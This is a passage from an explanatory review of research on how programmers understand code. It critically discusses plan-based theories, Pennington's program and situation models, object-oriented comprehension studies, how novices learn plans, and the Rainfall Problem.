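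In 1982, the unconventional version changed the novices' answers more than the advanced programmers', whereas the 1984 study found a bigger drop in accuracy among the advanced group. Soloway and Ehrlich predicted both results. The two can be reconciled because, in the square-root program, a second familiar plan leads to `read num`, but no familiar plan leads to a count that starts at −1. Knowledge of plans can therefore help or hurt someone reading an unplan-like program, so the theory needs to specify which expectation readers will follow when two conflict. For the square-root program, Soloway and Ehrlich judged that guarding the input usually matters more. Without a general principle, the theory is open to Thorndyke and Yekovich's complaint about story schemas, that it can accommodate almost any result.

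The square-root program also raises a question about scoring, because with `num = 0` before the loop, either answer gives a program that runs but breaks a rule. Reading in the number makes the zero useless, and calculating it makes the test useless. A novice who writes `num = num + 1` gets a program that correctly prints the square roots of 1 to 10, so calling this answer worse means ranking one convention above another. Davies prints the same pair as an example of the 1984 materials, so the scores in that study may partly measure agreement with the researchers about which convention matters more. The count in Beta doesn't have this problem, because `count = 0` gives the wrong average.

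### Recalling conventional and unconventional programs

A reader could know that a line is unusual without storing programs in memory as plans. The second 1984 study addressed this by testing recall. Only experts took part, and they saw the same programs as before with no lines missing. The two versions of each program differed only in two critical lines, which determined whether the program was plan-like.

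The experts saw a program three times. After the first time, they wrote down as much of it as they could, word for word. After the second and third, they could add to or correct what they had written.

Soloway and Ehrlich based their prediction on research into how people recall categories. People usually begin with the most typical members, so someone listing birds is likely to mention a robin before a penguin. If experts use plans to store a program, they should recall the critical lines of a plan-like program early, because those lines best represent the plan. In an unplan-like program, the corresponding lines represent no plan, so experts should not be especially likely to recall them early.

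The experts recalled more critical lines from the plan-like programs, and they recalled them earlier. This supports the theory, because the opposite result was also plausible. People sometimes remember a detail especially well because it is odd, as some of Bartlett's subjects did.

But guessing, already a problem in the earlier recall experiments, could produce the same result. A guess of `count = 0` is right in a plan-like program but wrong in an unplan-like one, so experts would score higher on the plan-like version even if they remembered both equally well.

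Détienne's own recall experiments suggest that people do fill gaps in this way. Experts who had checked a Pascal program for errors later recalled a counter named `J` as `I`, another common name for a counter. One expert recalled a `repeat` loop as a `while` loop, which most participants had expected at that point in the program. Another recalled a stock-management program as having a separate routine for creating records, which it did not have. In these few observations, people recalled a typical detail in place of the one they read.

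Such errors still support the idea that programmers have schemas, since the typical details must come from what people already know. But Soloway and Ehrlich's claim about comprehension holds only if experts use plans while they read, not just when they reconstruct what they have forgotten.

### Other reasons for the difficulty

Some of the unplan-like programs would be harder to understand even for someone with no plans. To complete Beta, but not Alpha, a reader has to notice that the loop processes 99999 before it stops, see that −99999 cancels this out, and realise that the count needs a similar correction. The experiment therefore compares an unusual program that needs several steps of reasoning with a more usual one that needs fewer.

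This kind of difficulty could also produce the interaction with expertise. If a program is so hard that almost everyone fails, experts can't do much better than novices. Beta was that hard, as only 7% of fairly experienced people got it right. If several of the unplan-like programs in the 1984 study were equally difficult, the advanced group would have lost its advantage on them whether or not plans were involved.

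The letter programs are a fairer comparison. They have the same number of steps and search in the same way, one for the first letter of the alphabet and the other for the last. The important difference is whether the name fits. An effect on this pair alone would be better evidence for conventions than an average over all the programs.

A reader might still complete a program from familiarity rather than with a plan. Anyone who has often seen `count = 0` near `total = 0` could write it without thinking about what a counter does. The square-root experiment is better evidence of the links that distinguish a plan from a common sequence of symbols, because to choose `read num`, a reader has to connect the missing line with the purpose of the test below it. The advanced programmers apparently made that connection even when `num = 0` suggested a different answer.

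Soloway and colleagues at Yale also decided for themselves which programs were typical, relying on their experience of teaching Pascal, on textbooks and on articles about good style. They acknowledged that Alpha was not the most typical solution to the averaging problem, because Pascal programmers would normally use a `while` loop with one read before it and another at the bottom.

Yet that conventional loop can be awkward to write. In another Yale experiment that Davies describes, programmers wrote correct programs more often in a modified version of Pascal, with a loop that let them read each number and then process it. Textbook style is therefore not always what people find easiest. Counting how often each pattern appears in real programs would have been a more independent measure of what readers expect.

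### Replications and later tests

Davies tested the plans and the conventions separately, using three groups of 15 participants. The novices had about two months' experience of Pascal, the intermediates had completed a nine-month course, and the experts were Pascal teachers or professional programmers who had used the language regularly for more than two years.

Instead of writing a missing line, the participants saw three possible fragments for each program and ranked them by how well they completed it. In one set of three programs, one fragment followed a plan and the other two broke it. In a second set, one fragment followed a rule of discourse and the other two broke it. For example, a program that printed a variable called `Max` could continue in any of these ways:

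| Start | Test inside the loop | What the program prints |
|---|---|---|
| `Max = 0` | If `Num > Max`, store `Num` in `Max` | The largest number |
| `Max = 999999` | If `Num < Max`, store `Num` in `Max` | The smallest number |
| `Max = 0` | If `Num = Max`, store `Num` in `Max` | Always 0 |

The intermediates and experts usually chose the fragment that followed the plan, and did so about equally often. Novices showed no preference. For the conventions, experts chose the conventional fragment more often than intermediates did, intermediates still preferred it to the alternatives, and novices again had no preference. Experts ranked the plan fragments fastest and novices slowest.

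These results suggest that programmers learn plans before they fully learn the conventions for using them. (The *Extended Online Appendix*, summarizing what appears to be the same experiment, states that intermediates do not use the conventions at all, which is a stronger claim than the thesis results support.) The experiment is also a useful check on the Yale findings because participants could see the unconventional answer and did not have to think of it themselves.

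But one of the two alternatives in each set of conventions was a faulty program, like the last row of the table. The plan fragments for the square-root program also included a faulty one, which tested for positive numbers and made them negative. A novice who chose such a fragment may have misunderstood the code, not just lacked a convention. Only the choice between the first two rows isolates whether people care about the name.

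The line between plans and conventions is not very clear either. Davies treats an unnecessary `Num = 0` before the square-root loop as a violation of a plan, but in the same thesis's account of the 1984 study, it is a conflict between rules of discourse. If researchers can classify the same line both ways, it is hard to be confident that people learn one kind of knowledge before the other.

In 1991, Wiedenbeck reached a similar conclusion about expectations using a different task. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, novice and advanced programmers studied programs, described what each one did, rated their confidence and then recalled the programs. Some programs had a false beacon, a familiar-looking feature that suggested the wrong function, which tended to mislead readers about what the program did. Because participants described the whole program, the experiment shows that a misplaced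 cue can affect a reader's understanding of it as well as the choice of a single line.

Breaking naming conventions does not always seem to hurt experts most. In 1994, Teasley compared programs that had meaningful variable names with programs that had nonsense names. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that nonsense names made it harder for novices to work out a program's function but had no effect on experienced programmers.

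The difference may be that a nonsense name gives no clue, while a name such as `least_letter` for the last letter gives a false one. An experienced reader can often work out a variable's role from the code alone. A false clue is more dangerous because the reader may see no need to check it. Détienne observed this in debugging, where experts sometimes overlooked an error because they strongly expected a particular value and did not check whether it was there.

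The brain responses described earlier were to broken syntax and wrong meanings, which are a different kind of violation. The line `least_letter = "a"` is syntactically correct and makes sense on its own, so a reader can find the problem only by comparing it with the test and assignment several lines later.

### How experts check a program

All the programs in the Yale experiments would fit on a page, which limits how far the results apply. In a short program, most lines belong to a plan that the experimenters chose in advance, and a reader can look at every line. Détienne reports that in Rist's experiment on grouping lines, experts relied on plans less when the programs were complex.

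Even in short programs, experts don't rely entirely on plans. In a study by Détienne and Soloway, experienced programmers thought aloud while filling in missing lines. When a program calculated an average, they ran parts of it in their heads with actual numbers, whether the program was plan-like or not. Détienne suggests they knew from experience that a counter inside a loop can interact with other parts of a program in unexpected ways.

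Running Beta with the numbers 4, 8 and 99999 would have exposed the mistake in `count = 0`, because the average would have come out as 4 instead of 6. Most of the people in the 1983 experiment did not try this or did not finish it. A plan can give a reader a quick and usually correct guess, but checking it means following the order in which statements run and the values that pass between them.

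## The program model and the situation model

The Yale experiments show that programmers know plans, but not that they remember programs as sets of plans. An expert who fills a gap with `count = 0` evidently knows how a counter works, but might still remember the finished program as some starting values, then a loop, then some arithmetic. Pennington tested whether programmers remember programs as plans or as sequences of this kind in two studies of professional programmers, published in *Cognitive Psychology* in 1987.

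### Two ways to divide one program

Readers who remember the orders program as starting values, a loop and some arithmetic are remembering it in text-structure units. These units are the sequences of statements, loops and conditionals that make up structured programs. Units can contain other units, so a program forms a hierarchy. Some computer scientists compare dividing a program into these units to breaking a number down into its prime factors. Keywords and indentation usually show where each unit begins and ends, so a reader can find the units without knowing what the program is for.

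Plans, which group statements by the goal they serve, divide the orders program quite differently.

| Line | Text-structure unit | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 `clients = 0` | opening sequence | client count |
| 2 `total = 0` | opening sequence | order total |
| 3 `inactive = 0` | opening sequence | idle count |
| 4 `for order in orders:` | loop | all three tallies |
| 5 `clients = clients + 1` | loop | client count |
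| 6 `total = total + order` | loop | order total |
| 7 `if order == 0:` | conditional inside the loop | idle count |
| 8 `inactive = inactive + 1` | conditional inside the loop | idle count |
| 9 `average_all = ...` | closing sequence | average over all clients |
| 10 `average_active = ...` | closing sequence | average over clients who ordered |

Line 2, for example, belongs with lines 1 and 3 in the text structure, because the three lines run one after another, but with line 6 in the plan for the order total.

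Pennington used priming, a method from research on reading prose, to find out which lines are closer together in memory. People recognise an item faster if they have just seen another item that is closely linked to it in memory. For example, someone who has studied the orders program might be asked whether it contained `total = 0`. They should answer faster after seeing `inactive = 0` if text structure organises their memory, but faster after seeing `total = total + order` if plans organise it.

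The two accounts also differ on which questions a reader should find easy. Someone who understands a program by building up from text-structure units should learn the individual operations and their order first, and find the program's purpose harder because working it out means combining several units. Someone who recognises plans should learn the purpose and the data flow first, which is the result Pennington originally expected.

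### Fifteen lines at a time

The first study had 80 participants, half of whom worked mainly in COBOL and half in Fortran. All had at least three years' professional experience, and the average was about ten. They read eight segments of 15 lines each, which Pennington had adapted from programs in use around Chicago. Each segment appeared on a screen for three periods of 90 seconds. After every period, the programmers answered yes-or-no questions about the segment. They then typed what they could remember of it after the first two periods, and took the recognition test after the third.

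In the test, the programmers saw 22 lines one at a time, seven of them false. Each false line used names from the segment but connected them with an operation the segment did not apply to them. The programmers judged about 92% of the lines correctly and took around two and a half seconds on each.

On average, the programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster when it followed a line from the same text-structure unit than when it followed a line from the same plan. Among the quarter who had done best on the comprehension questions, the difference was 237 milliseconds. So lines in the same text-structure unit seem to be closer together in memory than lines in the same plan, especially for people who understand the program well.

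The statistical evidence for the 105-millisecond difference is not very strong. The difference was significant when measured against the variation between programmers (p < .04), but fell just short of the usual standard when measured against the variation between lines of code (p < .06), as did the larger difference among the best readers. The result would therefore probably hold for other programmers, but is less certain to hold for other programs.

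One group saw half of the 32 target lines after a line from the same text-structure unit and the other half after a line from the same plan. A second group saw the reverse. One half of the lines took about 260 milliseconds longer to recognise than the other, more than twice the priming effect. Using two groups cancels out this difference on average, but a few unusual lines could still affect the result. Some targets appeared twice, once after each kind of line. For these, the priming effect went in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

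Lines in the same text-structure unit also tend to be close together on the page. Pennington balanced this distance across the whole set of targets, along with shared names, similar wording and whether the line shown earlier came before or after the target in the program. Pennington could not balance all of these for every target.

A more basic limitation is that the study had no condition in which the target followed an unrelated line. It can show that text structure had a stronger effect than plans, but not that plans had no effect. Seeing one line of a plan may also have helped programmers recognise another, but less than seeing a line from the same text-structure unit did. Pennington went further and argued that text-structure units, rather than plans, explain why experts recall code in chunks. She also rejected the analogy with chess masters, because the patterns programmers found quickly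 seemed to be few, general and marked by keywords. The priming result is consistent with these claims but doesn't establish them.

### Which questions were hard

The comprehension questions provide separate evidence. The examples in this table adapt Pennington's questions to the Python version of the orders program.

| Type of question | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single operation | Does `total` start at zero? | 15% |
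| Control flow | Does the program count the last client in the list? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does the value of `clients` affect `average_active`? | 28% |
| State | When line 8 runs, does `order` have one particular value? | 30% |
| Function | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

The order is close to what the text-structure account predicts. The programmers also answered questions about operations and control flow faster than other questions. The differences in accuracy were significant across programmers and across questions, so this evidence is somewhat stronger than the priming result.

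People who guess on a yes-or-no question are right half the time. If the programmers guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 70% of the answers about single operations but only about a third of the answers about function. A third is surprisingly low for professionals who had spent four and a half minutes on 15 lines.

Function was the hardest category only for the COBOL programmers. The Fortran programmers made fewer errors on function than on data flow or state, and Pennington suspected that they had got further. In both languages, the best quarter of readers did relatively well on function and the worst quarter did badly, though this difference was only marginally significant. Readers may have worked out a program's purpose late or run out of time.

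The languages may also have had an effect. Fortran programmers did better on control flow, and COBOL programmers on data flow. In the COBOL version of the orders program, the loop is a single statement that sends the computer to a block further down the page, while the Fortran loop contains the repeated statements. A reader of COBOL therefore has to connect the statement to the block before treating the loop as a unit. But the difference was not significant across questions, and the two groups also had different backgrounds.

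Pennington concluded that readers first divide a program into sequences, loops and conditionals, and give each a rough local purpose. A reader might label lines 1 to 3 of the orders program "set things to zero" without knowing what the three numbers are for. The reader connects `total = 0` with the additions in the loop and the divisions at the end only later, because those lines are in different units. The weakest readers did not always make such connections in the time they had.

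### Habit or nature

Readers might begin with control flow because people naturally think about procedures that way, or because programmers have learned to. The professionals in the study had almost certainly learned about loops and conditionals, and both of their languages make control flow easier to see than data flow.

Programmers organised their memory by control flow, but their languages, their training and a natural preference could all have contributed. Pennington pointed out that the opposite result would have been easier to interpret. If programmers had organised their memory by plans in spite of their languages and training, that would have been a good reason to call plans the natural form. Pennington also cited research by Smith and Spoehr that gives some support to a natural preference for control flow. In that research, people who read instructions for operating devices remembered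 a procedure by its steps whether or not the text set it out that way.

Other research had suggested that experts think first about function. In a 1984 experiment by Adelson, summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, experts and novices studied programs with flowcharts and then answered questions. Adelson concluded that experts form an abstract representation of a program and novices a concrete one. Pennington's best readers did understand function better than the others, but they also showed the strongest priming by text structure. Perhaps experts need the concrete representation to build the abstract one.

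### A program of two hundred lines

A segment of 15 lines gives a reader few clues to its purpose. Brooks had already objected in 1980 that programming experiments used programs of under 500 lines, while commercial ones could exceed a million, and that the participants were often students. He also doubted that timing people was a good measure of what mattered. Luke Church and Alan Blackwell recount these objections in the Psychology of Programming Interest Group's *Proceedings of the 34th Annual Workshop* (2023).

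For her second study, Pennington invited back 40 of the 80 programmers, 20 from each language, choosing those with the highest and lowest comprehension scores. They worked on a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to plan the wiring of industrial buildings. The program tracked the space for cables and the cables that designers had assigned to that space.

The programmers had to imagine that a colleague who maintained the program was about to go on holiday and needed them to make an urgent change. They studied the program for 45 minutes, half of them thinking aloud. Then they wrote a summary and answered 20 questions from memory. They learned what the change was only after that. They had 30 minutes to make the program produce an extra file and a list of exceptions, and then they wrote a second summary and answered another 20 questions.

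After the study period, the programmers again did best on control flow, with data flow close behind. They made more errors on function and state. Their summaries were also mainly about procedure:

| What the statement described | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Steps and their order | 57% |
| Data flow and the structure of the data | 30% |
| The program's functions | 13% |

After Pennington used the readers' explanations to identify lucky guesses, the better readers had still missed about 40% of the answers and the weaker readers about 60%. They had no listing to consult, so they might have made fewer mistakes at work. But someone with ten years' experience can evidently spend 45 minutes on a short program and remember only part of how it works.

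After the modification, the programmers now did best on data flow and function and worse on control flow. This change was larger among those who had thought aloud, although their overall accuracy was about the same as the others'.

Either the extra time or the modification task could have caused this. No one studied the program for another 30 minutes without changing it, so the study can't fully separate the two explanations. Pennington favoured the task, because participants who thought aloud differed from those who didn't, even though both groups had the same amount of time. People explaining a program may naturally talk about what it is for. The first set of questions may also have shown participants what to look for.

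### Two models of one program

Pennington explained the change with an idea from research on ordinary reading. In 1983, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch proposed that readers form two linked representations of a text. The textbase represents what the text says, including its details and main points. The situation model represents the people, things and events that the text is about. Readers need the textbase first, because they learn from it which events they have to make sense of.

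When the text is a program, the textbase becomes a program model. For the orders program, it might contain three values that start at zero, a loop that updates them, and two divisions. The situation model would contain a firm, its clients, and the fact that some clients ordered nothing this month. A sales manager who cannot read Python could still have that situation model, and a student with the program model could predict both results without knowing why anyone would want the second average.

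Some of the evidence for two models comes from the wording of the summaries. One programmer wrote about reading a file, comparing its contents with a table and creating a record. Another wrote that the program worked out the area for cables throughout a building. Programmers generally described procedure in programming terms and function in terms of cables and buildings. This fits the theory, but it is partly to be expected, since it would be hard to describe what a wiring program is for without mentioning wiring.

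Pennington described this explanation as speculative. She was more confident that programmers take time to build a representation of a program's functions, and that they had to work closely with the program before they could use that representation to answer questions.

It is also uncertain whether data flow belongs to the situation model. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, by Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck, describes the usual scheme, in which single operations and control flow belong to the program model, and goals and data flow to the situation model. But a reader can follow `inactive` from line 3 to line 10 without knowing that it counts people. And in Pennington's second study, the programmers answered data-flow questions nearly as well as control-flow questions even before the modification, when their situation models were supposedly still weak. So good answers about data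 flow are not clear evidence of a situation model.

### Going back and forth between the code and the world

Twenty of the programmers in the second study thought aloud, and Pennington used the recordings to find out what the best readers did differently. All of the programmers were experienced, so years of practice could not easily explain why some understood the code better than others.

The best readers used what Pennington called cross-referencing. After working out a procedure in the code, they translated it into terms of cables and buildings. If the translation made no sense, they went back to find their mistake. They also used what they knew about buildings to predict what the program should contain, then looked for it.

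The weakest readers mostly concentrated on either the program or the situation it dealt with. Some followed the code in great detail but seldom asked why it did what it did, and later got its purpose wrong. Others jumped to conclusions about the building from a variable name or a single action. A few of them made up rather fanciful stories about the program.

In the orders program, going back and forth between the code and the firm might help a reader find the division by zero. The reader can translate `clients - inactive` on line 10 as "the clients who ordered something". Thinking about the firm might then raise the possibility of a month in which nobody orders, and going back to the code would reveal that the program then divides by zero. A reader would miss the division by thinking only about sales, and might not realize from the arithmetic alone that the case could really occur.

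This comparison is between two small groups. Cross-referencing may improve understanding, or people may be able to do it only once they understand both the code and the building. An experiment that taught some programmers to cross-reference would help to separate these explanations. But Pennington had divided the programmers by their scores in the first study, so the grouping did not depend on the recordings.

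The ability to connect code with goals also distinguishes professionals from novices. Fix and colleagues based some of their questions on Letovsky's argument that programmers can usually tell a program's overall goals from its names and documentation, and can understand each line by itself, but find it hard to work out which code serves which goal. The novices and professionals who studied the Pascal program got these average scores.

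| Task | Novices | Professionals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the main goals of the whole program | 5.50 | 6.15 | 7 |
| Say which goals two of its procedures served | 2.8 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Explain how those procedures worked | 0.85 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Say what very simple pieces of code did | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Say what more complex pieces did, such as a sort | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Match different names for the same data | 1.43 | 3.55 | 7 |

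The groups did not differ significantly on the overall goals or the simplest pieces of code. Nearly everyone got the simple pieces right, so that task could not have shown much difference. The professionals were significantly better at everything else in the table. The novices therefore knew roughly what the program was for and could read its simplest parts, but had trouble connecting the two, as Letovsky's argument suggests.

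Their results also show that professionals know plans and can name them. This doesn't conflict with Pennington's findings, because a programmer can organise a program by its loops and sequences and still recognise that one of the loops is a sort.

Some of the professionals found the task odd. They usually read a program to fix or change something, and without that aim they weren't sure what to look for. Fix and colleagues therefore claim only that experts can form a broad representation of a program, not that they always do.

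The way people read code for a task can limit what they learn about it. In a study by Littman and colleagues, which the *Extended Online Appendix* summarises, some programmers systematically traced the data flow through a program before changing it, while others read only the parts they thought they needed. Both groups learned what the parts were, but only the systematic readers learned how the parts affected one another. Koenemann and Robertson's participants mostly read like the second group.

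### Novices and other languages

Several researchers then asked whether other readers, and readers of other kinds of language, also formed the program model first. In 1991, Corritore and Wiedenbeck tested novices on short and long programs, using Pennington's five types of question. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, the novices worked from the bottom up and mainly formed a program model. The better ones also understood the functions of the short programs, but not of the long ones. This fits the idea that a situation model takes extra work and that some readers never form one.

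Bergantz and Hassell studied how programmers understand Prolog the same year. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules and leaves much of the order of execution to the computer, so control flow is less visible than in COBOL or Fortran. According to Burkhardt and colleagues, experienced programmers still attended first to control flow and the structure of the data, and only later to goals. The evidence comes from what people said as they worked, so it may favour whatever is easiest to put into words. Still, it suggests that Pennington's order is not specific to the two languages she used.

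Object-oriented programs are a harder test. They consist largely of classes, which describe kinds of objects. A program for a university might have classes such as `Professor` and `Course`. Supporters of this style argue that it matches the way people think about the world. If so, readers should easily form a situation model.

Burkhardt and colleagues tested 30 professionals and 21 advanced students who were new to object-oriented programming. Everyone had 35 minutes to study a C++ program of about 550 lines that managed a small university's staff, students and courses. They then answered 54 yes-or-no questions. For the next 90 minutes, some documented the program with comments, while others reused parts of it to build a new program for a library. Everyone then answered a second set of 54 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

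| Group | Situation model, after study | Situation model, after task | Program model, after study | Program model, after task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, documenting | 74 | 82 | 60 | 64 |
| Novices, documenting | 68 | 69 | 58 | 66 |
| Experts, reusing | 73 | 76 | 56 | 60 |
| Novices, reusing | 63 | 75 | 58 | 54 |

Every group did better on the situation model from the start, which seems to reverse Pennington's result. But in their later analysis, the researchers warned that the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly, because they had no way to make the two kinds of question equally difficult. Their earlier analysis, *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, had treated the result as a reversal and suggested that object-oriented code helps readers form a situation model sooner.

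The questions do look unequal. One question about the situation model was whether the program defined a class called `Schedule`. A reader could answer it by remembering a name, and it concerns the program's text as much as the university's timetable. A question about the program model was whether the program contained a particular fragment of code, down to the details of the test.

The earlier analysis also split the situation model in two. People averaged 4.74 out of 6 on questions about objects and goals, but only 3.62 on questions about data flow and how objects used one another. The second score is close to the 3.55 they averaged on the program model, so the situation model's apparent advantage came almost entirely from the questions about objects and goals.

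Comparisons between groups are safer, because everyone faced the same kinds of question. Overall, experts scored 76% on the situation model and novices scored 69%. On the program model, experts scored 60% and novices 59%. Burkhardt and colleagues conclude that expertise affects the situation model but not the program model, at least when the novices are advanced students. But guessing would produce 50%, and program model scores that close to chance leave little room for experts to show an advantage. The program may have been too long for anyone to remember its details.

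The comments people wrote offer some independent support. In C++, one file usually lists what a class contains and another holds the code that makes it work. Experts wrote about 30 comments in the first kind of file and 10 in the second, while novices wrote about 11 and 30. The experts were apparently more concerned with what the classes were for, and the novices with how individual lines worked.

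The novices who reused the program made the largest gain in the table, from 63% to 75% on the situation model, which brought them level with the experts. Their scores on the program model did not rise. Novices who documented the program had the same extra time but hardly improved on the situation model questions. This is better evidence for an effect of the task than Pennington had, since she could not compare two tasks. But it rests on only ten people, who started with the lowest score of any group and so had the most room to improve.

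Experienced programmers may also read object-oriented code in a different direction. In *An exploratory study of program comprehension strategies of procedural and object-oriented programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck observed professionals studying and then changing a program over two sessions. Those who used object-oriented languages tended to work strongly from the top down. From the start, those who used procedural languages, such as the ones in Pennington's studies, worked more from the bottom up, and they did so even more once they began to make changes. They also read more widely, but after a series of changes both groups had looked at most of the code.

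## How plans are learned, and whether they depend on language and training

Novices often have trouble connecting the lines of a program they are reading with its goals. When they write a program, they have the reverse problem, because they know the goal and have to find lines that achieve it. In *Focus and Learning in Program Design*, Rist (1986) followed seven students through this process to see how plans form.

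### Building outward from one line

The students were taking their first Pascal course at Yale. Each wrote four programs over four weeks, and Rist recorded about 50 hours of their work. The programs came in pairs that needed the same plans but had different stories, so Rist could see whether students retrieved a plan the second time or worked it out again. In one pair, they calculated an electricity bill and then, two weeks later, a welfare payment that depended on the number of children in a family.

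The electricity company charged 9 cents a unit for the first 350 units, 5 cents for the next 275, and less after that. The table shows what four of the students' formulas give for a customer who uses 500 units.

| What the student has noticed | Calculation | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| This range has a rate of 5 cents | 500 × 0.05 | $25.00 |
| The earlier charge has to be added | 500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.09 | $70.00 |
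| Only the units above 350 cost 5 cents | 150 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.09 | $52.50 |
| Only the first 350 units cost 9 cents | 150 × 0.05 + 350 × 0.09 | $39.00 |

Only the last version gives the right bill. In every version, the student starts with the new rate and builds the rest of the formula around it. By the third version, the student has realised that the rate changes at 350 units, but uses this only to correct the new charge. The last step is particularly hard because the student has to replace the customer's usage in the older charge with a fixed number.

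Once students had worked out the formula, they could write it again without apparent effort. At first they still put the newer charge in front, and Rist saw this order as a trace of how they had built the plan. In the most advanced form, the 9-cent charge comes first.

Rist pieced this sequence together from students who each went through only part of it. One wrote the most advanced form straight away, while another started from the first stage on both problems. The sequence is therefore a plausible path, but seven students are too few to show that everyone follows it.

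A student working this way on the orders program might start with the division on line 9, which achieves the goal and comes near the end of the program. They would discover that the division needs a total and a count, then that both need updating, and then that the updates need a loop.

The method works less well when a goal needs code in two places. Some of Rist's problems used 99999 to mark the end of the input. Most students first wrote the line that reads a number and then noticed that it had to repeat. They usually didn't notice that their totals included 99999 until they ran the program. Some then subtracted it, either after the loop or by adjusting the starting values. Beta, the averaging program that most people got wrong in the Yale experiment, makes the same correction. A beginner fixing one fault at a time can therefore produce a program that experienced readers find very strange.

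The students found the standard Pascal solution, with one read before the loop and another at the bottom, extremely difficult. They tended to assume that one piece of code would achieve one goal. None of their repairs became stored plans. The students abandoned them or worked them out again each time, so meeting a problem two or three times was not enough to form a plan.

Even when students could retrieve a plan, it did not always fit the problem. In the welfare problem, about payments to unmarried mothers, four of the seven students wrote a separate case for mothers with no children. They had filled every slot in the plan without asking whether that case could occur.

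### The Rainfall Problem

Van Merriënboer and Paas report that students commonly finish introductory courses of 10 to 50 lessons with a serious lack of programming plans. The best-known evidence of students' difficulties comes from the Rainfall Problem, the exercise for which Johnson and Soloway built PROUST. Runestone Academy's *Teacher Note* gives the results from 1983, when Soloway set the problem at Yale.

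| Students | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Week 10 of the first semester | 14% |
| Second course | 36% |
| Third and fourth years | 69% |

The improvement may overstate what students learned, because those who found programming hardest may not have gone on to the later courses.

Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, prints a student's program that shows how familiar plans can fail when combined. The program has to reject negative readings and average the others. This outline shows the order of the student's steps.

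```
read rainfall
while rainfall < 0
    read rainfall again
while rainfall is not 99999
    total = total + rainfall
    count = count + 1
    read rainfall
```

The first loop rejects negative numbers, and the second keeps the total and the count. Each would work by itself. But the check applies only until the first valid reading, so with the readings 4, −2 and 99999, the program accepts −2 and gives an average of 1 instead of 4.

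Soloway's corrected version moves the check inside the main loop, just before the addition, but it still has a fault. After rejecting −2, the program prompts for another number, and if the user types 99999 to stop, it adds 99999 to the total. Evidently, even an expert on the problem can find it hard to merge two plans that are simple on their own.

Most students in introductory courses that teach functional programming have done fairly well on the problem, so Runestone Academy's further statement that every study in the following 30 years found it very hard is too sweeping. In functional programming, a program mostly computes new values from old ones instead of repeatedly changing a stored number. If the readings are in a list, a student can cut the list off at 99999, remove the negative numbers, and then average what is left, without having to merge these steps in one loop. This could explain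 some of the improvement, but a program that receives its readings in a list also avoids the trouble of asking for them one at a time.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Siegmund (2016), in *Modernizing Plan-Composition Studies*, argue that most research on combining plans was three decades old and left out problems that today's students face. They designed new problems with untidy data and tried them in several courses that taught different styles of programming. Students had to evaluate programs as well as write them, which is useful because someone who can't yet invent a good combination of plans may still recognise one.

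How a course teaches students to start a program also affects their mistakes. Some courses have students write an outline based on the type of data before they think about the particular problem. For a list, the outline might handle the first item and then repeat for the rest. Castro and Fisler (2016) gave students from such a course a problem unlike any they had seen. The students put the essential calculations into the outline, as Rist's account would suggest, but often relied too heavily on what the outline made easy and so combined their plans wrongly. An outline can help beginners start, but they still have to judge whether it suits the whole problem.

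### Teaching plans by name

Soloway thought courses should teach plans explicitly. Teachers tend to explain a language's statements and leave students to discover the plans from examples. Yale therefore built a library of plans for beginners and named each one, for example "sentinel-controlled running-total loop plan". A sentinel is a value, such as 99999, that marks the end of the input. The names are awkward, but Soloway argued that having a word for something makes it easier to think about.

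Names can also help students see that two problems are alike. Soloway's example is a program that reads a series of Ts and Fs until it reaches a `#`, then prints T only if every letter was a T. Both this program and one that averages rainfall read until a sentinel, update a stored result as they go, and need to handle the case where there is no input, even though the two problems seem to have little in common.

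Plans could also help students follow the common advice to divide a problem into smaller ones, because students don't know where to divide it. Soloway suggested that they look for parts they already know how to solve. Rist agreed that this kind of design depends on stored plans, but suggested delaying it until students could retrieve them, while Soloway wanted to supply the plans directly.

Soloway argued that courses should teach named plans, but did not compare students who learned them with students who didn't. Knowing the names might help students choose plans but leave them just as likely to combine the plans badly. Soloway therefore also wanted courses to teach ways of joining plans, the rules of discourse, and the habit of running a program in one's head to find unwanted interactions.

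In *Qualitative Analyses of Movements Between Task-level and Code-level Thinking of Novice Programmers*, Castro and Fisler (2020) studied how beginners use techniques that a course has taught them explicitly. Students at two universities thought aloud while solving problems that contained several tasks and some unfamiliar parts. Their success was related to how they moved between thinking about the tasks and thinking about the code. This movement resembles the cross-referencing of Pennington's best readers, and in both cases it is unclear which is the cause and which is the effect.

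### Coloured plans in Pascal and BASIC

Soloway treated plans as independent of any language, because an expert can write the same running total in Pascal, C or PL/I. The fact that a plan can be written in several languages does not establish that programmers in every language rely on it, and most of the early evidence came from people who used Pascal.

In 1988, Gilmore and Green tested the idea with experienced programmers in Pascal and BASIC, a simpler language then common among beginners and people outside computer science. The programmers looked for bugs in programs that used indentation to show control flow, gave each plan its own colour, did both, or did neither. According to Davies, Gilmore and Green made a prediction for each kind of bug.

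| Kind of bug | Example | Help expected from |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A missing quotation mark | Neither cue |
| Control flow | A missing `begin` | Indentation |
| Plan | An update to the wrong variable | Colour |
| Interaction between plan and control flow | A starting value set inside the main loop | Both cues together |

All four predictions held for the Pascal programmers, which is good evidence that plans were meaningful to them, but none held for the BASIC programmers. Gilmore and Green concluded that BASIC programmers see programs differently and depend more on control flow.

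The result counts against the view that all experts use the same plans, but it doesn't show that BASIC programmers have none. They might have used different plans from the ones the researchers coloured, or found the plans without help. The evidence that they relied on control flow is also unclear. Davies reports that none of the predictions held for BASIC, which would include the one about indentation, but says elsewhere that cues to control flow affected these programmers more.

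Gilmore and Green also concluded from the Pascal results that plans can't be the underlying structure of a program, because colour helped people find plan bugs but not other bugs. This inference is weaker than their first. A reader can find a missing quotation mark without understanding the program, so the colours would be unlikely to help with that kind of bug even if the reader remembered the program entirely as plans.

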